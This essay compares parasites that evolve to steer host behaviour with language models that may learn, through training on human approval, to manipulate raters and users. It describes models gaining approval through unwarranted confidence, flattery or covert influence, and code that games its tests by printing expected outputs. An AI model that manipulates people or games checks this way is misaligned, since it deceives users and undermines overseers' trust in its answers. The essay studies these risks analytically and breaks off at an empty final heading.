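# How Evolved Host Manipulation by Parasites Differs from Manipulation Learned in AI Training

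## Parasites that change host behaviour and models trained on human approval

Host manipulation is a change in a host's behaviour that a parasite causes and that helps the parasite survive or reach its next host. Biologists have reported it for viruses, fungi, single-celled parasites and several groups of worms. Parasites that happen to change their hosts' behaviour in useful ways leave more offspring, so over many generations natural selection can build an elaborate effect on the host without any planning by the parasite.

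Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained by a process that somewhat resembles selection. Training makes behaviours more frequent when they score well, and the score often depends on which answers people like. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that nobody can yet rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Parasites are a tempting model for this because their manipulation of hosts certainly arose without anyone intending it.

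### A worm that needs a bird to eat its host

The thorny-headed worm *Plagiorhynchus cylindraceus* lives as an adult in the gut of the European starling, and its eggs leave the bird in the droppings. A pillbug, a small land crustacean, swallows the eggs as it feeds. The young worm grows inside the pillbug until it can infect a bird, then stays there. The worm matures and breeds if a starling eats the pillbug, but dies if the pillbug dies uneaten.

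Healthy pillbugs keep to damp places under leaf litter, bark and rocks, which also hide them from birds. In 1983 the biologist Janice Moore tested whether pillbugs infected with a parasitic worm do the same. Wise de Valdez's textbook chapter *Behavioral Parasitology* describes the experiments. Moore fed some pillbugs carrot with worm eggs and others plain carrot, then waited three months for the worms to develop. She then watched the animals choose between conditions in small arenas, without knowing which were infected. Infected pillbugs spent more time in the drier half, more time out of shelter and more time on white ground, but they avoided light just as the others did.

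She then offered each of five caged starlings ten infected and ten uninfected pillbugs, on a tray with both dark, damp sand and white, dry sand. The birds ate 71% of the infected pillbugs and 44% of the uninfected ones. The sample was small, but the nestlings of wild starlings also carried the worm more often than they would have if their parents had picked pillbugs at random.

Suppose the whole gap came from a heritable trait of the worm, and that rival worms without the trait reached a bird 44% of the time. Worms with the trait would reach a bird 0.71/0.44, or about 1.6, times as often. A variant with that advantage would grow from 1% of the population to half in about ten generations. Real worms will not match these figures, because Moore compared infected with uninfected hosts, not two kinds of worm, and the tray test covered only a short part of a pillbug's life. The calculation does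 not require the worm to know what a starling is. A mutation might alter a substance that the worm releases, and the altered substance might happen to make pillbugs tolerate open ground. Birds would then eat more of those pillbugs, the mutation would appear in more of the next generation's eggs, and later useful mutations would build on it.

Richard Dawkins gave this idea its standard form in 1982. A phenotype is the observable result of an organism's genes, such as eye colour or antler length. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body that carries it. Genes are replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and bodies are their vehicles. Any effect that helps a gene get copied can spread, whether it appears inside or outside that body. A dam is part of the "extended phenotype" of beaver genes, and on this view the pillbug's liking for dry, open ground is part of the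 extended phenotype of the worm's genes. Dawkins's essay *The Extended Phenotypics Institute* imagines a laboratory in 2032 whose geneticists study variation in host behaviour as a phenotype of parasite genes and hardly care which organism a gene came from.

In *Pathways to understanding the extended phenotype*, Hughes (2013) describes a virus that makes caterpillars climb to a high place before they die, an effect researchers traced to a single viral gene. Hughes also concedes that the field had long been open to the charge of "adaptationist story-telling". Most studies had recorded odd behaviour in infected animals and called it adaptive if it looked complex enough to help the parasite.

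A parasite can change its host's behaviour without manipulating it. The change may just be a symptom of illness. Wise de Valdez found that a parasitic roundworm made mosquito larvae sluggish, which might have protected the worm by hiding its host from predators, but a predator ate infected and uninfected larvae at equal rates. The change may also help the host. Bumblebees carrying a parasitic fly's larvae seek out the cold and live longer as a result. Even when the change benefits the parasite by putting the host at greater risk, it can arise without an evolved mechanism. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites* explains that a parasite drains its host's energy, and the hungry host then takes more risks to feed and is caught by a predator. If hunger alone exposes the host to predators often enough, selection will not favour a further mechanism.

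Timing helps to distinguish manipulation from side effects of infection such as exhaustion. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* passes from a copepod, a tiny water crustacean, to a stickleback and then to a bird, and it dies if a fish eats the copepod too early. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, infected laboratory-bred copepods and filmed them after a three-millimetre drop that imitated a predator's failed strike. Young tapeworms made their hosts less active than uninfected copepods. Once the worms could infect a fish, activity rose again, although in this experiment only to the normal level. Simple exhaustion would not lift just when a more active host benefits the worm. Biologists still argue over what counts as manipulation, so Hafer-Hahmann's (2026) pooled analysis of 207 studies, *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, counted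 any change in behaviour that could plausibly affect transmission by making the host easier or harder to catch.

### How training shapes a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. The weights get most of their content from pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection and the developer adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more probable. Nobody rates the model's output at this stage. But the text includes people manipulating one another, in novels for instance, and Carroll and colleagues regard imitation of such passages as the simplest way for a model to learn manipulation. Developers cannot easily filter these passages out, because manipulation can be subtle.

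A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, typically example conversations that show the kind of reply the developer wants. As in pretraining, the model learns to imitate the text it is given, including its faults, and training does not take into account how a reply affects its reader.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. One complete attempt, from prompt to final score, is an episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score goes back to raters, people whom the developer pays to judge outputs. A rater sees a prompt with two or more replies and picks the better one. No company can put a person in front of every episode, so the developer uses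 the collected choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a number r. In the usual form, the reward model learns to satisfy

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A difference of 1 in r corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater prefers A, and a difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance. The developer then trains the language model to maximize r minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from the fine-tuned version.

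Suppose raters, who cannot check everything, prefer a confident answer to an equally good cautious one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the confident answer about 0.4 higher. At the optimum of the training objective, the odds of one reply against another are multiplied by e^(difference in r / β). With β at 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the confident one about 58 times as often as the cautious one. These numbers are invented, and real runs stop short of the optimum, but whenever β is well below 1, a slight, consistent bias in the raters becomes a strong habit in the model, even though the developer never specified confidence as a goal.

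Carroll and colleagues think that, without constraints, a system trained with RLHF probably has an incentive to get labellers' approval by any means, including manipulation. They mention an observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and suggest that this may be because the tone fooled the labellers. They offer no experiment to test this conjecture.

Developers can also train on ratings from users of the finished product. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply, and the developer either trains a reward model to predict the click or uses the click as the reward. The click records the user's immediate impression of the reply. Nobody has given the user instructions or paid them to check the answer, and the user has a stake in it that a rater lacks, for example when asking about their own business plan.

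In the remaining form of RL, the score comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests or whether its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. A reply's effect on a reader does not change the score. Training may still reward a trick, such as a program that prints the expected outputs without solving the problem, but this exploits a fault in the tests rather than manipulating a person.

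### Manipulation without a mind

In everyday use, the word "manipulate" implies scheming, which would exclude the worm and assume in advance that the model schemes. Unintended manipulation in training can be defined by behaviour and its causes alone. It is behaviour that wins approval or compliance by exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement, and that training reinforced although the developer did not aim for it. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on a single definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

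A model has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its error, during training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the model's output to its reward through a person's beliefs or mood, the model has an incentive to affect them. RLHF and training on thumbs-up ratings contain such a path, but RL with automatic tests does not. A model may not act on an incentive if training is too short or there is too little data. It can also learn to manipulate without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative text.

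The word "intent" could imply a mind, but Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that they are making no claim about theory of mind or moral status. They use the intent axis to distinguish regular patterns from accidents. One way to measure intent that they discuss comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

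By this test, the lineage of the pillbug's worm adapts, but the individual worm does not. If starlings began to hunt only on dark, damp ground, a single worm would presumably keep pushing its pillbug out into the dry. The lineage would change over generations, as worms with a different effect reached starlings more often. A model's weights also adapt while training lasts, so if raters' preferences change, the model's behaviour changes too. A finished model might also alter its approach within one conversation when a user reacts badly, which would go well beyond a switch tied to the parasite's own age, such as the tapeworm's. The definition above requires that training reinforced the behaviour, not that the model intended it, so it rules out one-off accidents without judging whether the model plans.

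Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it and does not accept it. On this account, deception is only one kind of manipulation, because one can also manipulate people with true statements, for example by telling a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes.

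Harm is the hardest axis to apply. The pillbug is clearly harmed, but whether flattery harms a user who enjoys it depends on values that people dispute. Some influence, such as a change in the default on an organ-donor form, helps the person but may still bypass their deliberation. Harm is therefore better treated as a separate question, after the mechanism is clear.

Error and misuse can look the same as manipulation from outside. A model that gives a wrong date because its training text had the wrong date has made an error. If it states the date with certainty because raters scored certain-sounding answers higher, the date is still an error, but the certainty is manipulation. One could test for the difference by giving raters the time and means to check answers, since behaviour that depended on what raters couldn't check should then become rarer with further training. Deliberate misuse,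 such as a disinformation campaign run on a chatbot, involves a person who wants the result. Carroll and colleagues set it aside, and parasites have no equivalent.

### How far the two processes correspond

| Parasites | Language models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite lineage and its genes | Model weights | Many lineages compete; a developer usually adjusts one set of weights |
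| Host | Rater during training, user afterwards | Worms meet the same kinds of host in every generation; a model can learn from raters and then meet users with other weaknesses |
| Transmission to the next host | Reward | Transmission is part of reproduction itself; reward is a number that the developer defines and can redefine |
| Random mutation | Differences between the replies a model tries | Mutation is blind; training calculates which way to move the weights |

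The starling has no counterpart in the table. The worm benefits when a third animal, the starling, eats its host, while a chatbot's reward comes from the person it influences or from a model of that person. Using a reward model makes the comparison less exact. Some of the reward model's quirks are copies of raters' weaknesses, and tactics that exploit those will probably work on people too. A language model that exploits quirks found only in the reward model earns a high score for text that no human would like, which is a training failure rather than manipulation. The weights are also an imperfect counterpart to a parasite lineage because they do not spread from person to person, although chatbot personas that users copy and pass on come closer.

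Whether unintended manipulation by AI is more or less likely than the parasite record suggests depends on the comparison and, just as much, on how the model was trained. One possible comparison is with the chance that a parasite lineage evolves manipulation when it would benefit from it. Another is with a model never trained on approval. The same model could seem unlikely to manipulate by the first comparison and likely to by the second. Pretraining can pass on manipulation found in human writing. Training on automatic tests doesn't reward influence over a reader, but training on approval from raters or from users does, though the conditions in those two cases are very different. The parasite comparison is relevant to these last two kinds of training. When influencing people would raise the score, does training find ways to do it more readily than natural selection found ways for parasites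 to change the behaviour of pillbugs?

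## What the parasite record shows and what it leaves out

To learn how often natural selection produces manipulation, researchers need to measure many parasites on one scale, not just study two striking cases, the pillbug and the tapeworm. Hafer-Hahmann's February 2026 meta-analysis pools 1,635 observations from 207 studies, covering 82 kinds of parasite and 80 kinds of host, most of them single species.

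All the parasites are helminths, or parasitic worms, that reach their next host when it eats their current one, which biologists call trophic transmission. For the years before 2015, Hafer-Hahmann started from an existing list of studies on host manipulation, and she searched for newer ones up to 2023. She kept a study only if it compared infected with uninfected hosts, measured them after the infection had taken hold, and let her judge whether the change made the host easier or harder to catch. She left out work on mating, reproduction and growth.

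### One scale for many behaviours

One study may time how long a shrimp stays near the surface, while another counts how often a fish flees. To compare them, Hafer-Hahmann converted each result to Cohen's d:

d = (mean of infected hosts − mean of uninfected hosts) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group differ from one another. Suppose uninfected pillbugs spend 20 minutes of each hour in the open, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and infected ones spend 27. Then d is 0.7. She made d positive if the change would probably make the host easier to catch and negative if it would probably make the host harder to catch. She had to infer this effect for most observations, because about 1,130 of them involved no predator.

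Her statistical model allowed for several observations coming from one study and for related species resembling each other. It gave these estimates, each with the range that holds 95% of the probability under the model:

| Worms in the host | Estimated d | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.82 | 207 |
| Mature (able to infect the next host) | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 | 196 |
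| Immature | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 | 49 |
| Changing from immature to mature | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 | 16 |
| Mature and immature together | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 | 11 |

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the d of 0.72 for mature worms means that a randomly chosen infected host is more exposed than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The overall average of 0.46 corresponds to 63%. The 0.08 for immature worms corresponds to 52%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Mature worms therefore have a substantial average effect, but infected and uninfected animals still overlap a great deal.

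On average, immature worms gave their hosts almost no protection from predators, which is odd because the worms die if the host is eaten too early. Theory predicted that protecting the host would evolve more readily than exposing it, and an earlier meta-analysis of thorny-headed worms alone found that immature worms protected their hosts about as strongly as mature worms exposed them. The average may hide strong protection in some pairs of worm and host and none in many others, since the pairing accounted for 19% of the variation among immature worms, compared with 1.5% among mature ones.

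Effects were larger when the right predator was present (d = 0.63) than when there was no predator (0.29). With predators in which the worm cannot live, d was 0.47 (interval 0.04 to 0.87). Manipulation is thus not precisely targeted at the next host, though the 0.47 estimate rests on only 20 studies. A few researchers measured directly whether predators caught more infected hosts. For mature worms, these tests gave a d of 1.04 (interval 0.31 to 1.82, from 32 papers). Hafer-Hahmann takes this as a sign that behaviour is a reasonable proxy for predation in many cases, but the interval is wide enough to include a much weaker or much stronger effect.

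### Reasons to expect a smaller true effect

Small studies in the collection report larger effects than big ones. The usual yardstick is the standard error, which describes how far a study's estimate is likely to stray by chance. For n₁ uninfected and n₂ infected hosts it is

SE = √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) ).

In the model for all parasites, the reported effect rose by 1.45 for every unit of standard error (interval 1.11 to 1.80). At a d of 0.5, a study with thirty hosts in each group has a standard error of 0.26, and a study with two hundred in each group has one of 0.10. The smaller study would therefore be expected to report an effect about 0.23 higher, which is half the overall average.

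Publication bias would produce this pattern. Researchers and journals tend to publish a small study when chance has inflated its result and to drop it when it finds nothing. Part of the slope could be arithmetic, because the formula for the standard error includes d², so a larger effect has a larger standard error. But among immature worms the slope ran the other way, with small studies reporting stronger protection, which is the effect researchers expected. Arithmetic alone is unlikely to produce that slope when the average effect is close to zero.

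Hafer-Hahmann kept the standard error in all her models to allow for the bias. However, 0.72 may still be the result expected from a study of ordinary size rather than a very large, unbiased one, because the software she used for the averages sets such a variable to its typical value by default.

Many studies used hosts that already carried worms when they were collected, and a bold animal may have caught the worm because it was bold. Experimenters can rule this out by infecting hosts themselves. For mature worms, the estimate was 0.47 (0.20 to 0.74) in experimental infections and 0.85 (0.58 to 1.11) in natural ones. For all stages together, the experimental estimate was 0.18, with an interval that included zero. Adding the method of infection improved the model's predictions too little for a firm conclusion, and laboratory infections might be milder than wild ones. Still, the gap is in the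 direction one would expect if some of the wild animals had been unusual before they were infected.

Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, found that the share of studies using experimental infection rose from none in the 1970s to about half in the 1990s, then fell below a tenth. They attribute much of the fall to research on new host-parasite pairs for which nobody has worked out how to infect the host in a laboratory.

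Robert Poulin, a parasitologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, analysed 137 comparisons of infected and uninfected hosts in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites* (2000). Reported effects shrank from the 1970s onward, but only for parasites that could gain if a predator ate the host (a rank correlation of −0.39 with year of publication). The 30 comparisons in which the parasite had no obvious benefit showed no clear trend. The shrinkage could reflect an early bias in favour of a fashionable idea, with the bias fading as critics appeared. It could also come from the choice of early subjects, since thorny-headed worms, which are strong manipulators, supplied five of the first six estimates of increased transmission. The larger 2026 collection shows no decline over time for mature worms, so reported effects seem to have settled.

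### Little family resemblance and no reliable predictor

Closely related worms hardly resemble each other in how strongly they manipulate their hosts, though they should if they mostly inherited this ability from distant ancestors. In Hafer-Hahmann's full model, parasite ancestry explained 0.3% of the variation and host ancestry 2.8%. Differences between papers explained 11%, and 84% remained unexplained. She considers this consistent with manipulation having evolved many times independently, and also points to differences between populations of one species and to experiments that selected tapeworms for stronger or weaker manipulation.

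The figure does not show how many times manipulation evolved. Manipulation could evolve once in a lineage and then change quickly in strength, leaving little resemblance among related species. Noisy measurements would also blur any resemblance. Poulin notes that the ability seems to be ancestral in thorny-headed worms, so dozens of species in that group may represent a single origin.

Theory also predicts when manipulation should benefit a parasite. If the predator a worm needs to reach already eats most of the hosts, the worm gains little by exposing its host further. It gains more where such predators are rare or the host lives only briefly. Where many other animals eat the host and kill the worm, selection should disfavor manipulation that makes the host easier for every predator to catch. Manipulation may also use energy that the worm could put into growth.

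Hafer-Hahmann tested stand-ins for these conditions: the host's size, life span and position in the food chain, the worm's adult size, where in the body it lives, the habitat, and the kind of animal that must eat the host. None clearly improved the model's predictions. Worms bound for birds seemed to manipulate most, and those bound for land vertebrates, mainly mammals, least. But bird parasites are especially well studied, and the improvement from including the kind of animal vanished when she removed extreme results. The stand-ins may be at fault, since a figure for a whole species doesn't show how many fish live in one stream. In the one field test she cites, thorny-headed worms tended to manipulate less where fish were more plentiful. For now, nobody can predict from a worm's circumstances how strongly it will manipulate.

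### Adaptation or side effect of illness

Under the side-effect hypothesis, the altered behaviour is a by-product of infection that natural selection never favoured for its effect on transmission, even if it happens to benefit the parasite. Hafer-Hahmann's broad criterion includes such by-products, so her 0.72 measures how much more exposed infected hosts are, whatever the cause.

Poulin had set out conditions for calling such a change an adaptation in *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995), after complaining that researchers often applied the label on intuition:

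- The change is complex.
- It shows signs of "purposive design", meaning a close fit between the change and the job it does. No designer is implied.
- It has arisen independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites, which makes adaptation more likely.
- It demonstrably raises the fitness of the parasite or of the host.

Most of the published changes he surveyed were simple increases or decreases in something the host already did, though a few were very complex. He saw some signs of independent evolution in distantly related groups, but most studies had not shown any gain in fitness, and few examples met more than two of the conditions. Two decades later, Schutgens et al. (2015) cited his review among others and still wrote that relatively few studies had conclusively ruled out illness as the cause.

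The pillbug case meets these standards fairly well, since infection changed several of the animal's habits but not all, and starlings ate more of the infected animals. The tapeworm in the copepod does not meet the standard of complexity, because its host only becomes less active and later more active, yet the timing closely fits the worm's needs. This suggests that requiring complexity is too strict. If a small change in activity is enough to get the host eaten, selection need not produce anything more elaborate. But illness also causes small changes in activity, so a researcher who finds one needs a further experiment to tell manipulation from illness.

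For Poulin and Maure, the decisive experiment is a predation test, which checks whether the next host catches infected animals more often under realistic conditions. Biologists had run such a test on only 26 of the 138 combinations of host and parasite they had studied, and had looked for the mechanism in fewer than a fifth. Predation tests are limited, though, because predators also catch more of the animals that are merely ill.

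*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that must reach a cat to complete its life cycle, is a famous but shaky example of host manipulation. Infected rodents are said to lose their fear of the smell of cats. The science writer Carl Zimmer describes a critical review of the experiments, which found that infected animals became more active in some studies, became less active in others and did not change in others. Results on learning, memory, anxiety and time spent near cat urine also conflicted. The reviewers argued that even a change that makes the rodent easier prey could be a side effect of infection.

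In a 1994 meta-analysis, as Poulin later recalled, the parasites that changed host behaviour most were those with no apparent benefit from the change. The comparison did not account for whether hosts became easier or harder to catch, but it does show that infection can greatly alter behaviour without benefiting the parasite.

The host may also be acting in its own interest. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (de Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) describes behaviours by which insects avoid infection, slow a parasite's growth once infected, or limit the damage it does. Wood ants, for instance, carry conifer resin into their nests, and infected ants survive better where there is resin. So an infected insect that starts behaving differently may be medicating itself. Poulin's fitness condition requires a fitness gain to either the parasite or the host, so a researcher still has to find out which one benefits.

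The same change in a host can be both a symptom of illness and an adaptation of the parasite. *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation across host and parasite taxa* (Lafferty and Shaw, 2013) lists draining the host's energy and damaging its nervous system among the ways that less sophisticated parasites could manipulate it. A worm might first weaken its host by accident, and selection might then favour worms that did so at the right age. The 2026 results fit that account, but they also fit illness alone. Mature worms affect the host more than immature ones, but they are often larger and may simply make it sicker. The well-timed recovery of the tapeworm's host is better evidence for adaptation.

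### The missing denominator

For a comparison with AI training, it would be useful to know the base rate at which parasite lineages evolve manipulation when it would help them. An average effect does not give this rate. The mean d would be 0.72 if every mature worm shifted its host by 0.72, and also if half of them shifted it by 1.44 and the rest did nothing. Hafer-Hahmann attributes about 50% to 80% of the variation to real differences rather than chance, depending on the model, so the worms probably do not all have the same effect.

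The worms in the sample are also not typical. Poulin's review of convergence among parasites sorts those that live in or on animals into six basic strategies, only one of which is trophic transmission. Within that strategy, research has concentrated on a few convenient species. According to Poulin and Maure, 34% of studies from 2005 to 2010 dealt with two genera of thorny-headed worm, and 39% used a single genus of small crustaceans, *Gammarus*, as the host. Hafer-Hahmann adds that dramatic cases attract more attention, so unstudied worms may manipulate less on average.

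A broader analysis by Hasik, de Angeli Dutra and colleagues (2022), *Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions*, pooled 154 studies of how parasites affect competition, mutualism, predation and similar interactions between their hosts and other species. On average, infection made no significant difference to the outcomes. This does not contradict the 0.72, because effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, which also mixes parasites that would gain from a change with parasites that would not. But it is a reason not to treat the trophically transmitted worms as representative.

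An invented example of 1,000 parasite lineages shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In 300 of them, the parasite can complete its life cycle only if a predator eats its host, and 60 of these manipulate their hosts. Another 14 manipulators are among the remaining 700. Manipulation would bring a net gain to only 100 of the 300, because in the others predators already eat enough hosts or the drawbacks are too great. All 60 manipulators belong to these 100. Biologists notice strange behaviour more easily than normal behaviour, so they study 40 of the 60 manipulators but only 10 of the 240 others. They publish all 40 positive results and 4 of the 10 negative ones.

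| Lineages in the denominator | Manipulators among them | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 with published results | 40 | 91% |
| 50 that biologists studied | 40 | 80% |
| 100 that would gain from manipulating | 60 | 60% |
| 300 that need a predator to eat the host | 60 | 20% |
| All 1,000 | 74 | 7% |

The same imaginary world yields rates from 7% to 91%, even though every observation is correct. Selective study alone raises the rate from 20% to 80%. Among the 300, 60 are manipulators and 240 are not, so the odds of being a manipulator are 0.25. Biologists studied two thirds of the manipulators and one twenty-fourth of the others, so a manipulator was 16 times as likely to get into the sample. The odds in the sample are therefore 0.25 × 16 = 4, which is 80%. If a manipulator had been only 4 times as likely to get in, manipulators would have made up 50% of the sample. Nobody knows this factor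 for real worms, so nobody can calculate the true share from the published one.

The row with 100 lineages is the relevant comparison for models trained on human approval, because influence brings a benefit in both cases. Biologists are least able to fill in this row. They would have to know which lineages stand to gain, and the ecological measures that should have identified them were not reliable predictors. The rates for all parasites would understate the risk for these models, while the published cases would overstate it by an unknown amount.

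The evidence that host manipulation evolved repeatedly is stronger than the evidence for how often it evolves, because showing repeated origins doesn't require knowing how many lineages could have evolved it. Worms that must reach a predator to continue their life cycle, hairworms that drive insects into water, and fungi that make ants climb before they die are too distantly related for shared ancestry to explain the resemblance. In each case, the parasite's next stage depends on where its host goes or what catches it. Selection without foresight has therefore produced ways to change behaviour in several kinds of parasite and host. Counting these cases still leaves out the lineages that never evolved manipulation, how many generations they had, and how many variants arose in them.

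## Timescales: how fast manipulation arises and how fast it is resisted

There are three timescales to compare: calendar time, the number of rounds of selection, and the time hosts or people take to respond. Training looks faster than evolution in calendar time, since natural selection presumably took a great many generations to build the tapeworm's well-timed effect on the copepod, while a company can prepare a new version of its chatbot in weeks. A round of selection is a generation for a worm and an update for a model. In an update, the developer adjusts the weights once after scoring a batch of episodes.

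According to *Evolutionary nightmare* (Schnydrig, 2019), a news report from the Swiss water research institute Eawag, the tapeworm *S. solidus* spends one to three weeks in a copepod and several more months in a stickleback, which a bird must then eat. Even if every stage went smoothly, the worm would go through perhaps two or three rounds of selection a year. If a developer made 1,000 training updates of ten minutes each, to use invented figures, the run would end within a week, while the tapeworm would need more than 300 years for as many rounds. This comparison leaves out how much information each round carries.

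The number of rounds does not by itself determine how long manipulation takes to appear, because a trait can grow stronger much more easily than it can start. When a trait already varies within a population, selection only has to favour some existing gene variants over others. Breeders predict the result with the equation

R = h² × S.

S, the selection differential, is the average of the individuals that breed minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. R is the change in the next generation's average. Suppose copepods become 10 points more active, on some scale, as their worms mature, and a breeder keeps only a group of worms whose hosts average a 20-point increase. S is then 10. If h² is 0.3, R is 3, so the next generation of worms would raise activity by 13 points without any new mutation.

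A new effect on the host cannot begin this way, because without heritable variation h² is zero and so is R, however strictly the breeder selects. A worm first has to be born with a mutation that happens to affect the host's behaviour. If one egg in a hundred million carried such a mutation, the first would take a century to appear, on average, in a population that laid a million eggs a year. Most such mutations would then disappear by chance, because most worms die before they breed.

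### Three generations of selection on the tapeworm

In *Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation*, Hafer-Hahmann (2019) bred *S. solidus* for three generations, selecting some worms for stronger manipulation and others for weaker. As Schnydrig describes it, she infected copepods, filmed how active they were when a disturbance spread through the water, and separated the worms in very active hosts from those in less active ones. She then let the worms mature and infected new copepods with their offspring. The difference in behaviour between the two groups of hosts increased with each generation.

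Worms differ genetically in how strongly they affect a copepod, and their offspring inherit the difference. Most earlier studies compared infected with uninfected animals, which cannot show this. Natural selection can act on a heritable difference, but heritability does not prove that the effect evolved as manipulation, since a worm could also inherit a tendency to make its host ill.

Hafer-Hahmann found no obvious drawbacks that held back the change, so the energy that manipulation uses may not slow its evolution much. Manipulation may still have drawbacks in nature that don't appear in a laboratory. The experimenter decided which worms would breed, so a worm's chance of breeding didn't fall if its host's behaviour would have attracted the wrong predator in the wild.

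The experiment shows how quickly selection can adjust manipulation, but not how long manipulation took to arise, because the worms already manipulated copepods before selection began. The groups began to diverge at once, as expected if selection was acting on variants already present. Three generations also leave very little time for a useful new mutation to appear and spread. To observe manipulation arise, researchers would have to start with a parasite that does not affect its host's behaviour and keep selecting long enough for a rare mutation to appear.

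Existing variation can also run out. In *Response to selection for parasitism of a suboptimal, low-preference host*, researchers reared a parasitoid wasp, an insect whose young grow inside another insect and kill it, on an aphid that it normally uses little. The selected wasps parasitized six times as many of these aphids as control wasps did in the second generation and eight times as many in the third, but the selected wasps' own rate did not rise between those generations.

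*Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* reports an experiment in which researchers selected another wasp for killing more of a fruit-fly pest. Over the first four generations, the wasps showed about 0.17 of the change selected for. After seven generations the figure was zero, and the small remaining differences could have been due to chance. Selection can change a trait quickly while the population has useful variants, but further change may then depend on new ones arising. These wasps were not selected for steering a living host, but the same limit would apply to a worm that was.

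A quick change in a trait may also bring a smaller benefit than expected. In *Selection on an extreme-yet-conserved larval life-history strategy in a tapeworm*, *S. solidus* developed faster in copepods and could infect sticklebacks earlier after four generations of selection. But its ability to infect sticklebacks was only weakly heritable, which limited the gain in fitness.

### Copepods selected for resistance

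In the companion experiment, *Behavior out of control*, Hafer‐Hahmann (2019) selectively bred the copepods instead. Tapeworm eggs keep for some time in a refrigerator, so she could infect every generation of hosts with worms from the same three unselected families, which meant that only the hosts could evolve.

She filmed each copepod after a simulated predator attack on days 6 to 8 of the infection, when the worm was too young to infect a fish, and again on days 13 to 15, when it was ready. The copepod's average activity in the later period minus its average in the earlier one gave a single score for how strongly the worm manipulated it. She bred a susceptible line from males with high scores, a resistant line from males with low scores and a control line from males picked at random. In the starting generation she exposed 463 copepods, of which 159 became infected. Later generations had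 these numbers, with infected animals in brackets:

| Generation | Control line | Susceptible line | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 (52) | 261 (126) | 265 (162) |
| 2 | 72 (31) | 216 (104) | 216 (95) |
| 3 | 216 (77) | 195 (75) | 219 (88) |

Over the whole experiment, the susceptible line scored higher than the resistant line (p = 0.019). The control line fell in between and did not clearly differ from either. The copepods therefore seemed at first to have evolved resistance.

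But selection had mostly changed how active the copepods were in general. Susceptible copepods were generally more active than resistant ones whether or not they carried a worm, whereas a defence against the worm should not have changed the behaviour of uninfected copepods. Hafer-Hahmann had chosen the score to avoid this problem, since subtracting one period from the other should have cancelled out a copepod's usual level of activity. It did not, because young worms seem to have reduced their hosts' activity effectively whatever its usual level, while mature worms were less effective at raising it. A naturally active copepod could therefore show a bigger difference between the two periods. The worms' size, development and success at infecting copepods did not change.

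The differences between uninfected copepods of the two lines shrank after the first generation, so Hafer‐Hahmann thinks real resistance might evolve given more time. She also cites signs of resistance in other small crustaceans, where populations that had lived with a thorny-headed worm were less affected by it than a population that had not.

The worms responded faster than their hosts in these two experiments, but the experiments were not evenly matched. Adult female copepods are too opaque to check reliably for worms, so Hafer-Hahmann selected only males and mated them with unselected females. Selecting only one parent halves the expected response, and Schnydrig's description suggests that both parents of each worm came from a selected group. Each copepod population also started with at most ten males and fifteen females, so chance could have shifted gene frequencies. Weaker selection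 might explain why the copepods' response was small, but not why it was mainly in their general activity.

In nature, a host may evolve resistance slowly simply because it seldom meets the parasite. Going by Moore's test with starlings, a gene that blocked the worm's influence would raise an infected pillbug's chance of survival from 29% to 56%. Assuming nothing else affects how many offspring a pillbug leaves, the gene would spread from 1% of the population to half in about seven generations if every pillbug carried a worm, 93 if one in ten did, and 950 if one in a hundred did. The worm variant in the earlier example needed only ten generations, because every worm lives in a pillbug and gains from the trait. Infection with *S. solidus* also seems to be rare among wild copepods, so selection for resistance there is probably weak.

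Generation length can reduce or worsen this imbalance. Kalbe, Eizaguirre and colleagues write that biologists usually expect parasites to adapt faster than hosts because parasites have larger populations and shorter generations. But the tapeworm and the stickleback have similar generation times, so one would expect them to adapt together. The predator that the parasite needs to reach can also evolve a defence. *Winning the arms race* (Sheath, Dick and colleagues, 2018) compared how fish fed on infected and uninfected prey, and found that fish that shared an evolutionary history with the parasite had a lower risk of infection.

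### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

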